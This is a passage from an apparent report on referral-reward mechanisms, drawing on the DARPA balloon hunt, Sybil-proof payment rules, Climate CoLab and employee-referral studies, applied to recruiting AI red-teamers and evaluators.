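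Later work, including *Collusion-proof And Sybil-proof Reward Mechanisms For Query Incentive Networks* (2023), starts from the 2005 result. Chen and colleagues cite two extensions of the fixed-payment model in which a similar change appears at b = 2. One covers networks where a few people have very many acquaintances, and the other allows answers to differ in quality.

The result for split contracts doesn't quite apply to the halving rule, though, because the theory lets people settle terms with their neighbours, whereas the MIT team fixed the fraction at a half for everyone. With exact halves, the first person in a chain of 13 gets 1/4,096 of the finder's reward. If sending an answer up the chain costs 1 unit, that person will refuse unless the finder's reward is at least 4,096 units. The MIT team didn't have this problem, because its website recorded who had invited whom, so the answer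 didn't have to travel back up the chain.

The model also leaves out the rivalry between Gita and her friends. Babaioff and colleagues point out that people in a query incentive network either have the answer or can't produce it, so someone without it loses nothing by asking a person who might have it. This fits a search for an evaluator with a rare specialism reasonably well, but it fits a search for a jailbreak less well, because the person passing on the call could also try to find one.

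### People reached and people who joined

The balloon hunt's branching factor, 0.80 or 0.93, does not seem to fit these theorems. Both figures are below 1, so the theorems would imply that no reward could reliably find something very rare, but the MIT team found all ten balloons.

The two branching factors measure different things. In the theorems, b is the number of acquaintances each person could ask, and the payment rule determines how far the question spreads among them. The balloon figures count only people who signed up, so they already reflect friends' decisions about whether to tell them and their own decisions about whether to join. The MIT team also started with 845 seeds, whereas the theorems start from a single root.

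People can invite far more others than end up joining. In the newsletter study in *Time Critical Social Mobilization*, subscribers who recommended the newsletter invited 2.96 people on average, but only 0.26 of them signed up. An AI developer would need to know how many suitable people each red-teamer could approach, but the balloon data can't provide that number.

### Referral income and a person's own effort

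People who have recruited others can earn money without searching themselves. In *Game Theoretic Analysis of Tree Based Referrals for Crowd Sensing Social Systems*, Kandhway and Kotnis (2016) work out how this affects people's effort. In their model, tasks arrive one after another, and everyone in a referral tree is equally skilled and competes for them. People choose how often to try for a task, and trying more often takes more effort. The first to try gets the task and the finder's reward, and everyone above that person in the tree gets a share.

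People with no recruits work hardest. Call their level of effort 1. Everyone else's effort is 1 minus a deduction for each person below them in the tree, and it can't fall below 0. The deduction is that person's own effort multiplied by the referral reward as a fraction of the finder's reward. Under the halving rule, this fraction is a half for a direct recruit and a quarter for a recruit's recruit. (Kandhway and Kotnis print a formula that makes these fractions half as large, but differentiating their payoff function gives the figures used here.)

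So if Gita has one recruit, who has recruited nobody, she works half as hard as she would without one. If she has two such recruits, she stops working, because a recruit might have taken any task she takes, and she would then have earned half as much for no work. In an example that Kandhway and Kotnis calculate, a person with three recruits does nothing, and under the halving rule a second person also does nothing. If the fraction is a third instead of a half, the second person does some work, but total effort falls because the finder's reward is smaller too.

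They also simulated randomly grown trees and found that total effort levelled off as the trees got bigger. They conclude that recruiting many people may not bring a proportionate increase in work, and they attribute this to free riding. But their formula suggests that much of the levelling off happens because people competing for a limited stream of rewards hold back as more rivals join, with or without referral income. If F is the sum of everyone's effort levels on the scale above, total effort is (F − 1)/F of a ceiling, or 80% when F is 5 and 95% when F is 20. If nobody earned anything from referrals, everyone's level would be 1, and 20 people would still reach 95% of the ceiling.

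The ceiling is proportional to the finder's reward. The halving rule gives the finder only half of a fixed budget, so the ceiling is half as high as it would be if the finder got everything. An organiser can avoid this by paying the referral reward on top of the full prize, though that costs more. If the finder's reward is too small to justify the effort of trying, nobody in the model does any work, however many people have joined.

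Kandhway and Kotnis offer no data on how real people respond, and their assumption of equal skill matters a lot for red-teaming. If Gita knows many people but is poor at finding jailbreaks, the developer loses little when she stops searching, and may even gain if she spends the time recruiting. In *Productive Output in Hierarchical Crowdsourcing*, Nath and Narayanaswamy assume everyone in such a tree has limited effort to divide, and use shared rewards to maximize the group's total output. But if only Gita knows a particular attack method, nobody will try that method once she stops, even if her recruits make as many attempts as before.

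## Fake accounts, collusion and false reports

The MIT team paid rewards to accounts, and one person could open several. Creating extra accounts to collect several shares of a reward is called a false-identity attack, or Sybil attack.

### The attack on the halving rule

Suppose Ana tells Ben about the hunt, Ben tells Chloe, and Chloe finds a balloon. An honest report earns Chloe $2,000, Ben $1,000 and Ana $500. But Chloe could use her own link to sign up a second account and report the balloon from there. The second account gets $2,000 as the finder and her first gets $1,000 as its recruiter, so she makes $3,000. Ben's reward drops to $500 and Ana's to $250. With three fake accounts, Chloe makes $3,750 of the $4,000 and Ben gets $125. *Time Critical Social Mobilization* gives the general result: with m fake accounts, the finder collects v(1 − 1/2^(m+1)), which approaches the whole sum v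 as m grows.

Fake accounts cost the organiser little, since the total payout can't exceed $4,000, but they take most of the recruiters' reward and so weaken their reason to recruit. If every finder adds three fake accounts, a person earns $3,750 for their own find and only $125 for a find by someone they recruited. Telling equally able friends then pays only once more than 30 people are searching, instead of more than two.

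Recruiters can cheat too, as Babaioff and colleagues point out. Ben could invite a fake account of his own and use its link to recruit Chloe. If she finds a balloon, he gets $1,500 and Ana gets $250. He can set this up before anyone finds a balloon and use the same link for all his recruits.

A one-level referral reward doesn't solve the problem, because Chloe can act as her own recruiter and collect the whole referral reward, leaving Ben with nothing. Payments for sign-ups, like the $1 per new member in the Tag Challenge, are even easier to abuse, because someone can earn money from a fake account without finding anything.

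The MIT team found no successful attack in its data, but suggests that people may not have had time to spot the opportunity. There were also only ten finds. If each finder had a one-in-five chance of cheating, and the team could recognise every case, it would still have had an 11% chance of seeing none. In a bounty that runs for years, people can learn from each other's payouts, prepare accounts in advance and repeat a trick that works.

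### Rules that make fake accounts unprofitable

One repair is to shrink everybody's reward as the chain gets longer. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2020), in *Sybil-proof Answer Querying Mechanism*, propose what they call a double geometric rule. In a chain of n people, the person at position j receives

(1 − α)^(j − 1) × α^(n − j) × δ

Here δ is the reward for a finder with no recruiter, and α is a number between 0 and 1/2 that the organiser chooses. If α is 1/3, each recruiter gets half as much as the next person down, as in the halving rule. With δ at $4,000, Chloe gets $1,778, Ben $889 and Ana $444. If Chloe adds a fake account, the chain has four members and her two accounts get $1,185 and $593, the same $1,778 in total. A second fake account reduces her total to $1,383.

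*Collusion-proof And Sybil-proof Reward Mechanisms For Query Incentive Networks* shows that if each recruiter gets a fraction f of what the next person gets, the finder's reward must fall by a factor of at least 1 + f for every extra account in the chain. For f = 1/2, that is a factor of 1.5, which the example above just meets. Under the MIT team's rule, the finder's reward stays the same however long the chain is.

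The direct referral mechanism of Chen and colleagues gives most of the money to the finder and the finder's direct recruiter, and a token sum to everyone else in the chain. A recruiter can create many fake accounts, but only one of them can be the finder's direct recruiter. The recruiter's reward also falls with depth in the chain, so fake accounts move the recruiter to a position that pays less.

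In an invented example that leaves out the token sums, a direct recruiter gets $600 in first position, $400 in second and $200 in third. A finder gets $2,200 in first position, $1,600 in second, $1,200 in third and $1,000 in fourth. Chloe, in third position, earns $1,200 as a finder. If she adds a fake account and reports from fourth position, she gets $1,000 as the finder and $200 as the recruiter, so she gains nothing. The schedule already pays each finder as much as they could earn by adding fake accounts.

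The expected cost of searching h levels deep grows like h² if people can each ask more than one other person on average, so doubling the depth roughly quadruples the cost. If everyone can ask exactly one other person, the cost grows like nh², where one person in n has the answer.

These are averages, however. If the first person asked has the answer, the payment can be exponential in h, because that person could have invented a long chain of accounts. To set the rewards, the organiser also has to know how many people each participant can ask, which a developer looking for red-teamers would not know. The protection also holds only while people are uncertain about who will win.

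### The almost-uniform and hybrid schemes

Babaioff and colleagues use competition to discourage fake accounts. In their almost-uniform scheme, the organiser sets a maximum chain length H and a referral reward β, measured as a fraction of the basic prize. If the finder is at position h, the payments are:

- 1 + β(H − h + 1) to the finder
- β to everyone else in the chain
- nothing to anyone if the chain is longer than H

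Suppose the basic prize is $2,000, β is 0.1 and H is 10. Chloe, the finder and third in the chain, gets $2,000 plus eight times $200, or $3,600, and Ana and Ben get $200 each. The total is $4,000 for any chain of up to ten people. Chloe would gain nothing by adding a fake account, because the $200 it earned would be deducted from her finder's reward.

Ana could still double her $200 by adding a fake account above Ben. But this would push everyone below her down one level, and those at the bottom would fall outside the limit of ten and have no reason to take part. If everyone tells three others, the bottom level holds about two-thirds of her tree, so she would double her reward for each winning recruit but lose those people as possible winners. She might accept that loss if she had few rivals outside her tree, because a smaller tree also improves her own chance of winning.

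The proof therefore requires enough outsiders to know of the offer. If all of them are seeds, it needs at least 2/β + 13. It also assumes that everyone can tell at least three people, and that all who know of the offer are equally likely to succeed, which is unrealistic for red-teaming. The organiser can choose between two extremes:

- With β = 1/H, the total payment is only twice the basic prize, but the scheme needs 2H + 13 seeds, or 33 in the example.
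- With β = 1, it needs only 15 seeds, but the total is H + 1 times the basic prize, or $22,000 in the example.

The hybrid scheme combines the two: seven seeds start short trees with the generous reward, and the other seeds start long trees with the small reward. The short trees spread the news widely enough to create competition for the other seeds. The minimum number of seeds is 14 in the paper's introduction and 15 in its detailed theorem. Most people who hear the news are in the small-reward trees, so the expected total payment is at most three times the basic prize. In the worst case it is 2 + log H times the basic prize, where the base of the logarithm is the number of people each participant can tell.

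### Dropping the recruiter

Protecting against fake accounts gives finders a reason to bypass their recruiters. A lone finder could pose as both a recruiter and a finder, so a rule that removes the incentive to do this must pay a lone finder at least as much as it pays a real recruiter and finder together. A finder who has a recruiter therefore gains at least the recruiter's share by ignoring the recruiter's link and signing up directly. Under the double geometric rule, Chloe would get $4,000 that way instead of $1,778.

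In the theoretical models, participants can't leave out their recruiters, because people can take part only through whoever told them. In the version for Bitcoin, cryptographic signatures stop people from removing earlier names from the chain. An AI developer with a public sign-up page has no such protection. If it can't tell who its participants are, any referral payments it offers will give people a reason either to invent recruits or to leave out their recruiters.

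### Why no rule stops everything

In this literature, collusion means that several people pose as one. For example, Chloe could let Ana report the find and then share the money with her and Ben. Zhang and colleagues prove that no rule can pay everyone in a chain of three or more and also make both fake accounts and collusion unprofitable. (They consider rules that depend only on people's positions and the length of the chain.)

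To prove this, suppose the rule pays A to a lone finder, q1 and q2 to the members of a chain of two, and p1, p2 and p3 to the members of a chain of three.

1. A lone finder must not gain by posing as two people, so A is at least q1 + q2.
2. Neither member of a chain of two must gain by posing as two people, so q1 is at least p1 + p2, and q2 is at least p2 + p3.
3. Together these make A at least p1 + 2·p2 + p3.
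4. Three people must not gain by posing as one, so A is at most p1 + p2 + p3.

Both limits on A can hold only if p2, the middle person's payment, is zero. The only rules that resist both kinds of cheating are "two-headed mechanisms", Zhang and colleagues' term for rules that pay only the first person and the finder. Under such rules, Ben would have no financial reason to tell Chloe.

The table compares the rules for the chain of Ana, Ben and Chloe. The one-level rule pays $2,000 and $1,000, and the two-headed rule pays $1,000 to the first person and $2,000 to the finder. The other rules pay the sums given above.

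| Rule | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Chloe with one fake account | All three together | All three posing as one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | $500 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 | $3,500 | $2,000 |
| One-level | $0 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| Double geometric | $444 | $889 | $1,778 | $1,778 | $3,111 | $4,000 |
| Direct referral | $0 | $400 | $1,200 | $1,200 | $1,600 | $2,200 |
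| Almost-uniform | $200 | $200 | $3,600 | $3,600 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Two-headed | $1,000 | $0 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |

The almost-uniform scheme doesn't contradict the theorem, even though it pays everyone and neither kind of cheating in the table gains anything. The theorem requires that a fake account is never profitable on a given chain, and Ana's would be profitable if Chloe still won. The scheme only makes a fake account unprofitable on average, before the winner is known.

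*Collusion-proof And Sybil-proof Reward Mechanisms* also offers a compromise that allows a little cheating through both fake accounts and collusion. When each recruiter gets half as much as the person they recruited, one fake account raises a person's income by about 10%, but adding a second turns that gain into a loss. Three people posing as one gain about 7%, compared with 29% under the double geometric rule. With fractions other than one half, fake accounts can pay better, but they never more than double a person's reward.

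Babaioff and colleagues also prove that when recruits compete with their recruiters, no fake-proof rule can make passing the call on honestly a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever everyone else does. Suppose Ana's friends tell nobody and always report from third position, adding a fake account if they need one to get there. If Ana adds no fake account, the chain is Ana, the friend and the friend's fake account. If she adds one, the chain is Ana, her fake account and the friend. Both chains are the same length, but in the second Ana also collects the middle reward. Honesty can be her best choice here only if the middle reward is zero. But then Ben, who is in the middle when Chloe wins, would earn nothing by telling her and would only create a rival.

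So people's willingness to pass the call on depends partly on what they expect others to do. (Zhang and colleagues do claim a dominant strategy for their rule, but in their model recruits are never rivals and don't respond to a recruiter's fake accounts by creating their own.)

### Checking identities

All this difficulty arises because people can open extra accounts for free. If the organiser pays only people whose identity it has confirmed, Chloe needs a real accomplice for each extra position in the chain. The organiser could then return to the halving rule, which gives finders no reason to drop their recruiters and under which people who pose as one person earn less in total.

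The MIT team suggested certified addresses, reputation ratings and criminal prosecution as safeguards, but didn't estimate their cost. The cost of checking people depends heavily on when it happens. At an assumed $10 per person, checking all 4,400 of the team's recruits at sign-up would have cost $44,000, more than the prize. Because only people in a winning chain get paid, the team could instead have checked just the ten winning chains at payout. No chain had more than 14 people, so this would have cost at most $1,400.

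Checks may also deter skilled red-teamers who prefer to stay anonymous. If the check happens at payout, they could do the work and then find that they can't collect. For a developer that already vets its testers, as OpenAI did for its biology bounty, the checks would add little expense and do little to worsen these problems.

Real accomplices would still pass. Under the halving rule, Chloe and a cousin who poses as her recruit would together get $3,000 instead of $2,000. The organiser can make this riskier by cancelling the whole payment if it discovers the trick. Cheating then pays only if the chance of discovery is below one in three. Under the same penalty, a cheating winner of the Climate CoLab contest would have risked the $10,000 prize to gain the $1,000 referral reward, which would pay only if the chance of discovery were below one in eleven. Referral rewards are therefore easier to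 protect when they are small compared with the finder's prize.

### False balloons and a sabotaged puzzle

Even with one account per person, the organiser must find out which reports are true. Naroditskiy, Rahwan and colleagues (2012), in *Verification in Referral-Based Crowdsourcing*, count 186 balloon reports to the MIT team, of which 124 were false. *Reflecting on the DARPA Red Balloon Challenge* gives a worse ratio, with 30 to 40 accurate reports among more than 200. Some false reports were mistakes and others were deliberate. Naroditskiy and colleagues think sorting true reports from false ones was probably the most decisive factor in the contest.

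The MIT team identified false reports mostly by hand. People who had seen the same balloon described its location in different ways, using an address, a crossroads or a landmark, while false reports of the same location tended to be identical. The team also compared the reported location with the sender's internet address, and rejected a Florida sighting sent from the Los Angeles area. DARPA hadn't announced that the balloons would have a DARPA banner and an attendant beside them, so faked photographs often lacked both.

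Other teams had people check the reports. The Georgia Tech team tried to speak to each spotter and, when it couldn't, phoned businesses near the reported balloon. It believed that its promise to give the prize to charity had discouraged lies. The iSchools team sent observers, who helped expose a faked photograph of a balloon over Providence, Rhode Island. Rutherford and colleagues warn that misinformation on social media has become more common and more sophisticated since the challenge.

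Paying for true reports gives nobody a reason to send false ones, but it doesn't stop people who want the search to fail. In DARPA's Shredder Challenge of 2011, teams competed for $50,000 to reassemble five documents from more than 10,000 shredded pieces. A team from the University of California, San Diego, let the public help with its puzzles online, and saboteurs repeatedly attacked the work in progress. The team solved three of the five puzzles and finished sixth, while a team of eight people won. Naroditskiy, Jennings and colleagues (2013), in *Crowdsourcing Dilemma*, blame open entry for this kind of weakness, although it also brings in people with many different skills.

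A shared puzzle is easier to sabotage than a balloon hunt because a saboteur can undo other people's work. A false balloon report wastes the organiser's time but leaves the true reports intact. A developer that collects separate reports from red-teamers is in a similar position to the balloon hunt's organiser, unless it also asks them to build on each other's work in a shared space.

### Should recruiters pay for false reports?

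The 2012 verification paper proposes that recruiters do the checking. In its model, some people send false reports by mistake, whatever the payments. The recruiter can check a recruit's report at a cost c before passing it to the organiser. If an unchecked report turns out to be false, the recruiter pays a fine. Checking is worthwhile if

fine × share of reports that are false > c

According to a news release from the UC San Diego Jacobs School of Engineering, the Tag Challenge winners had a related plan for their own contest. They would reduce the reward of anyone who submitted an unverified report, by about $20 if verification would take an hour. At $20 per check and the balloon hunt's rate of two false reports in three, the fine in the model would have to be more than $30. If only one report in twenty were false, it would have to exceed $400, because a recruiter who didn't check would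 rarely be fined.

The reward must also cover the recruiter's effort. If each check costs the recruiter $20 in effort and one report in three is true, the recruiter checks three reports on average to earn one reward, so the reward must be at least $60. The halving rule paid the finder's recruiter $1,000. Naroditskiy and colleagues prove that halving needs the smallest total reward of any rule that splits money by fixed fractions up the chain. If everyone passes up a fraction f of what they receive, the finder's recruiter keeps f(1 − f) of the total, which is largest, at a quarter, when f is one half.

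That result does not apply if people can create fake accounts. Chloe's recruiter may be another of her own accounts, in which case she would be checking her own report. Naroditskiy and colleagues acknowledge that if a group controls the whole chain, someone outside it probably has to check. They also model checks as always correct and leave malicious reports for later work.

For red-teaming, a fine could drive away useful recruiters. Suppose Ana has a friend with a 1% chance of sending a valid report and a 20% chance of sending an invalid one, and the referral reward is $1,000. If Ana can check reports for $20 each, inviting the friend is worth $5.80 to her on average. If she lacks the skill to check, inviting the friend is worth $4 with a $30 fine, and loses her $10 with a $100 fine. The fine would most affect people who know many others but can't judge a jailbreak themselves, and these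 are the people that paying the whole chain is meant to attract. It would also discourage them from inviting anyone whose ability they were unsure of.

Fines are also hard to collect, especially from volunteers who have earned nothing yet. Naroditskiy and colleagues suggest that a permanent system could replace fines with a loss of reputation, which would reduce future earnings. Another option, proposed in *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (2016), is a hierarchy in which each person rechecks part of the work of those below them, so the organiser has to check only a limited amount.

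A developer could use a milder version of the fine. It could offer recruiters who can test reports extra pay for doing so, and deduct from that pay if a false report gets through. Recruiters who only make introductions would lose nothing when a recruit makes an honest mistake, but would forfeit their referral rewards if they helped fake a report.

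## Whether referrals bring in better people, and whether they can find evaluators

Almost anyone can recognise a red balloon, so the MIT team needed recruits in many places more than it needed skilled ones. Testing an AI model takes skill, and referrals are worth paying for only if they reach people who have it. The closest field test of whether they do comes from contests for climate change proposals.

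### The Climate CoLab Social Network Prize

Climate CoLab, the MIT website mentioned earlier, typically ran more than a dozen contests a year, on topics such as cutting emissions from transport. Expert judges chose the finalists, and one proposal usually won a grand prize of $10,000. In April 2014 the staff added the Social Network Prize, the referral reward that paid $1,000 to the person who invited the winner and half as much at each further step up the chain. They ran it again in 2015 and 2016 but promoted it most in 2014.

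Anyone who entered an e-mail address got a personal link to share, without having to join the site or have any ideas about the climate. Duhaime and colleagues used browser cookies to trace who joined through which link, so they missed people who saw a link and later joined from another browser.

More than 36,000 people in over 100 countries clicked on a link, and over 1,000 of them made their own links. Only 351 became members, about 1% of those who clicked. Of these, 309 were direct recruits, who came through an existing member or a link posted by staff. The other 42 were indirect recruits, who came through someone the prize had drawn in.

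| Group | Members | Wrote a proposal | Became finalists | Won a contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recruits | 309 | 52 | 13 | 7 |
| Indirect recruits | 42 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| All other members | 78,039 | 1,227 | 228 | 120 |

About 16% of the recruits wrote or helped to write a proposal, compared with 1.6% of other members. Among proposal authors, 28% of recruits became finalists, compared with 19% of the others. If the two groups were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 7% of the time (p = 0.074). In 2014 an indirect recruit won the $10,000 grand prize, so that year's referral rewards, which cost less than $2,000, paid for the chain that led to the winner.

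### How far to trust the comparison

The paper contains some misprints. It gives the share of other members who became finalists as .003%, but 228 out of 78,039 is about 0.3%. It also reports chi-squared values of 137,353 for the difference in writing proposals and 130,757 for the difference in becoming finalists. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from those expected if both groups behaved alike. In a two-by-two table it can't exceed the number of people, here 78,390. The paper's counts give about 467 and 205. Both differences are still highly significant, because chance alone would produce a value above 11 less than once in a thousand tries.

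The comparison group is a more serious problem, because nobody was randomly assigned to be a recruit. The other members include everyone who had ever registered, for whatever reason. The recruits had just read about a $10,000 prize for the best proposal when they joined, so they were probably more likely to enter, regardless of who had sent them the link. A fairer comparison would be with people who joined at the same time after seeing an ordinary advertisement for the same prize. Comparing only people who wrote proposals removes part of the problem, but the evidence from that comparison is much weaker.

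Many of the direct recruits may not have had a recruiter who could win the $1,000 prize. Staff, who weren't eligible for it, posted links on the CoLab site, Twitter, Facebook and Reddit, and Duhaime and colleagues count everyone who joined through those links as a direct recruit.

Duhaime and colleagues also suggest that people further from the site's existing members had better ideas. Their evidence, which they call suggestive, is that three of the five indirect recruits who wrote proposals became finalists (p = 0.129). If one of those three had not become a finalist, the p-value would have been about 0.6.

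Even a clear advantage for indirect recruits wouldn't show that paying the whole chain had worked. If Ana joined through a staff link and then recruited Ben, Ben counts as an indirect recruit in the study. But Ana recruited him directly, and a one-level reward would have offered her the same $1,000. To isolate the effect of the payments further up the chain, the staff would have had to offer some people a one-level reward and others rewards for the full chain.

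The prize seemed to spread the contest geographically. In a survey, 80% of the 55 recruits who replied lived outside the United States, compared with 54% of all respondents. All eight recruited finalists who replied also lived outside the country, but if 80% of recruits do, a group of eight would all live abroad by chance about one time in six. The recruits resembled everyone else in age, gender and education.

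### What employers have learned from referral bonuses

Employers have used referrals on a much larger scale, almost always with a reward for the direct recruiter only. For *What Do Employee Referral Programs Do?* (2022), Friebel, Heinz and colleagues randomly divided the 238 stores of a European grocery chain into five groups for 13 months. One group had no referral programme, one only encouraged workers to refer people, and the other three also paid bonuses of €50, €90 or €120, mostly on condition that the recruiter and the recruit both stayed for five months. The largest bonus was worth about 40% of a month's take-home pay.

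Encouragement alone produced no referrals. Larger bonuses produced more, but even at €120 only 5% of new workers came through the programme. These recruits were 45% less likely than similar workers to leave in any given month. The advantage shrank as the bonus grew, from 85% at €50 to 40% at €90 and 35% at €120. These figures are imprecise because the programme brought in only 85 people. Friebel and colleagues had expected the pattern, because people who recommend only suitable friends for a small bonus lower their standards for a larger one.

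An AI developer could have the same problem. The referral reward that persuades Gita to tell her rivals about a bounty may also persuade her to tell people with little talent. If the developer pays only for valid jailbreaks, Gita earns nothing from weak recruits, but the developer still has to read their submissions.

Referrals also depended on the kind of work. Surveys suggested that people hesitated to recommend grocery jobs to friends because they thought the jobs were bad. When the company extended the programme to logistics and food production, which people found more attractive, referrals made up three times as large a share of hires. By analogy, red-teamers may be more willing to recommend a paid contract than a bounty that leaves most entrants with nothing.

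Most of the grocery chain's gains came from workers nobody had referred. Turnover fell by about 15% across the stores with a referral programme, even where no one made a referral, apparently because workers liked having a say in hiring. This drop accounted for about 95% of the savings. A developer with a standing panel of evaluators might see some of this benefit, but an open bounty has no staff to retain.

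### Do recruiters know who is good?

People can stay in a job without being good at it. *The value of hiring through employee referrals in developed countries* (Hoffman, 2017) reports that some studies find referred workers more productive than others, some find them less productive, and some find no difference. (Hoffman also worked on the grocery experiment.) One reason the findings differ is that employers choose whom to hire. If they take a recommendation as a good sign, they may hire referred applicants with weaker CVs. Referred and non-referred hires may then perform equally well even though the recommendations were informative.

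Pallais and Sands (2016), in *Why the Referential Treatment?*, avoided this problem by hiring everyone who applied at $3 an hour or less on oDesk, an online marketplace for freelancers. They first hired experienced workers in the Philippines and asked each to recommend up to three others, without offering a reward. They then invited the recommended workers and a random sample of other workers to apply. Of the recommended workers, 68% applied, compared with 6% of the others.

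One of the jobs resembled an evaluator's in form, though it required much less skill. Workers tested an airline website by answering questions about it every other day for 12 days. Referred workers did better than non-referred workers and were less likely to drop out, and their CVs explained little or none of the difference. This was true even when they knew that their recruiters would never learn how they had done. Sending recruiters daily updates and hinting that their own promotion depended on their recruits made no significant difference. Four months later, a new firm where none of the recruiters worked hired people from both groups. The referred workers still did better, so the recruiters must have known something about the people they chose.

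They had no money at stake, however. Beaman and Magruder (2012), in *Who Gets the Job Referral?*, tested what happens when recruiters do. They paid 561 men in Kolkata to solve puzzles by arranging coloured squares according to logical rules, then offered each man a fee to come back with a friend or relative who would be good at the same task. For some men, the fee was a fixed 60, 80 or 110 rupees. For others, it was 60 rupees plus a bonus of up to 20 or up to 50 rupees, depending on how well the recruit did. The typical man in the study earned 110 rupees a day.

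A larger fixed fee didn't change whom the men brought. With the bonus of up to 50 rupees, they were about 8 percentage points more likely to bring a co-worker and 7 points less likely to bring a relative, but the average recruit still performed no better. Only men who had solved the puzzles well themselves chose better recruits under the bonus. Under fixed fees, a man who scored one standard deviation above average brought a recruit who was barely better than an average man's recruit. Under the large bonus, the difference was about 0.4 standard deviations. Only the more able men could predict how well their recruits would do.

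Burks, Cowgill and colleagues found something similar in data from call centres and trucking companies. Referred workers brought in more profit than others, and the difference came from people referred by highly productive workers. Hoffman therefore suggests that firms ask their best employees for referrals, though these employees already make more referrals than their colleagues.

Rewards along a referral chain have an advantage over most hiring bonuses because a recruiter earns nothing until someone finds the balloon or the jailbreak. This gives able red-teamers the kind of incentive that worked in Kolkata, but it helps less higher up the chain, where people may never have met the finder. If Ana recruits Ben and Ben recruits Chloe, Ana may know whether Ben has useful friends, but she has to rely on him to judge whether Chloe is good at jailbreaks.

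### Recruits who resemble their recruiters

People tend to associate with people like themselves, which sociologists call homophily. This helps an organiser when the shared trait is ability. Hoffman cites a finding that truck drivers recommended people who drove about as many miles and had about as many accidents as they did. But referrals narrow coverage when people share a background or a way of thinking. If Gita's five friends learned their methods from the same forum as she did, recruiting them adds attempts but few new kinds of jailbreak.

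Tying the reward to the recruit's performance doesn't necessarily help. *Do Job Networks Disadvantage Women?* describes a recruitment drive in Malawi in which men recommended few women, whether or not their reward depended on how well the recruit performed. Yet the men could name qualified women when the researchers asked for them. This suggests that a developer could remedy such gaps cheaply by asking each red-teamer for a particular kind of person, such as someone who negotiates for a living. An employer can also pay more for referrals of the people it lacks. The consulting firm Accenture announced in 2016 that it would pay larger bonuses for referrals of Black and Hispanic people, women and veterans.

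Health researchers have developed a more systematic approach, called respondent-driven sampling, for groups that have no membership list, such as people who inject drugs. *Respondent Driven Sampling* sets out the procedure. The researchers choose a few initial participants, called seeds, and usually give each one three coupons to pass on. Anyone who brings in a coupon and qualifies is paid for an interview and can then hand out coupons too, earning a further payment for each successful recruit. Each recruitment payment goes only to the person who passed on the coupon. The limit on coupons stops a few people with many contacts from filling the sample with their friends.

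In theory, the influence of the seeds disappears after about four waves of recruitment, according to *Measuring transnational social fields through binational link-tracing sampling*. Suppose, for example, that half of all potential red-teamers are security researchers, every seed is one, and everyone recruits their own kind 80% of the time. The first wave is then 80% security researchers. The second is 68%, because the non-researchers in the first wave mostly recruit other non-researchers. The third is 61% and the fourth is 56%, close to the true share of 50%.

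But the organiser gets participants from every wave, not just the fourth, and the later waves are small if the branching factor is below 1. In this example, outsiders would make up 31% of all participants at the balloon hunt's branching factor of 0.80, but only 6% at 0.26, the factor for the newsletter that the MIT team used for comparison. Starting with a more mixed group of seeds would help more than waiting for the chains to lengthen.

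Health surveys often produce long referral chains. *The Right to Be Counted*, a survey of First Nations and Métis adults in Winnipeg, reached 1,090 people in up to 26 waves. At Climate CoLab, only 12% of the recruits were more than one step from a member or a staff link. Recruiting is easier for the surveys because they pay for an interview that any eligible person can give, while CoLab's recruiters earned something only if their recruit, or someone further down the chain, won the grand prize.

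Guaranteed payments don't always keep recruitment going, though. *HIV Infection among Men Who Have Sex with Men in Kampala, Uganda* describes a study that issued 1,706 coupons and got 455 back. The study had to add six seeds to the original eight, and recruitment slowed after the authorities arrested activists and men accused of homosexuality. Red-teamers face far smaller risks, but those who worry about legal trouble or revealing their identity may also be reluctant to pass on a friend's name.

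The payments can also weaken the personal connection that makes a referral informative. In *High variability of HIV and HCV seroprevalence and risk behaviours*, a study of people who inject drugs in eight German cities, the share of participants who said they had got their coupon from a stranger ranged from 14% to 46% across the cities. Referrals between strangers still spread the news of an offer, but the person referring can't judge whether the recruit is any good.

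The method doesn't remove homophily either. In a simulation in *Estimation and correction of bias in network simulations*, when people preferred to recruit their own gender, the sample overstated how much people associate with their own gender by about 15% on average. Surveys can partly correct for biased recruitment by giving some people's answers more weight, but this wouldn't help a developer. If a sample that should be half negotiators contains nine programmers and one negotiator, giving the negotiator's results five times the weight wouldn't uncover any more jailbreaks.

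### When to pay for introducing an evaluator

An evaluator may test a model for months and correctly conclude that a safeguard works. With no flaw found, nothing triggers the reward, so the organiser has to tie payment to something else. It could pay when it hires the evaluator, when the evaluator has done a certain amount of work, or when a check shows that the work was good.

Paying recruiters when their candidate is hired is simple and quick, but it resembles the fixed fees in Kolkata. Recruiters have a reason to suggest anyone who can get through the interview, and able recruiters have no particular reason to suggest their best contact. The organiser then has to rely entirely on its own selection to separate strong candidates from weak ones.

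Mercor pays referrers a share of what the recruit earns in roughly the first 20 hours of work. This screens out people who never start or whom the client quickly drops, but not people whose mistakes take longer to notice, because by then the referrer has earned the full reward.

Waiting longer to pay the reward would test recruits more thoroughly, but they may behave differently until it is paid. In the grocery chain, referred workers had 36% fewer absences than others during the five months before the bonus was due, but no fewer afterwards. The difference was only marginally significant, and Friebel and colleagues suggest that recruits may have wanted to protect their friends' bonuses. An organiser that needs an evaluator for a year would do better to pay part of the reward at the end of the year than all of it after the first month.

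Paying referrers for the quality of their recruits comes closest to the bonus that worked in Kolkata, but the organiser needs a way to measure that quality. The organiser could plant known flaws in a test model and count how many the evaluator finds. Suppose Ana can recommend either a strong evaluator, who notices 70% of flaws, or a close friend, who notices 50%. She earns $1,000 if her recruit finds at least 60% of the planted flaws.

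With ten planted flaws, the strong evaluator passes 85% of the time and the friend 38%, so recommending her friend costs Ana about $470 on average. With forty flaws, the pass rates are 94% and 13%, and recommending her friend costs her about $800. If doing her friend a favour is worth $500 to her, she will recommend the strong evaluator instead only with the longer test.

Besides taking time, a test of this kind favours evaluators who look for the sorts of flaw its designers thought of, so the organiser would need designers with different backgrounds. The test should also count false alarms, because otherwise evaluators could pass by reporting everything that looks odd.

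In other respects, referrals are better suited to finding evaluators than to finding jailbreaks. People who lack a rare skill aren't competing with the friends they refer, and fake accounts are less of a threat because an organiser has to confirm the identity of anyone it hires.

### Keeping evaluators independent

An evaluator's report is more credible if the evaluator gains nothing from its conclusion, which is why Clymer and colleagues would keep a developer's shareholders off the red team. Referral rewards can also create conflicts of interest, though smaller ones.

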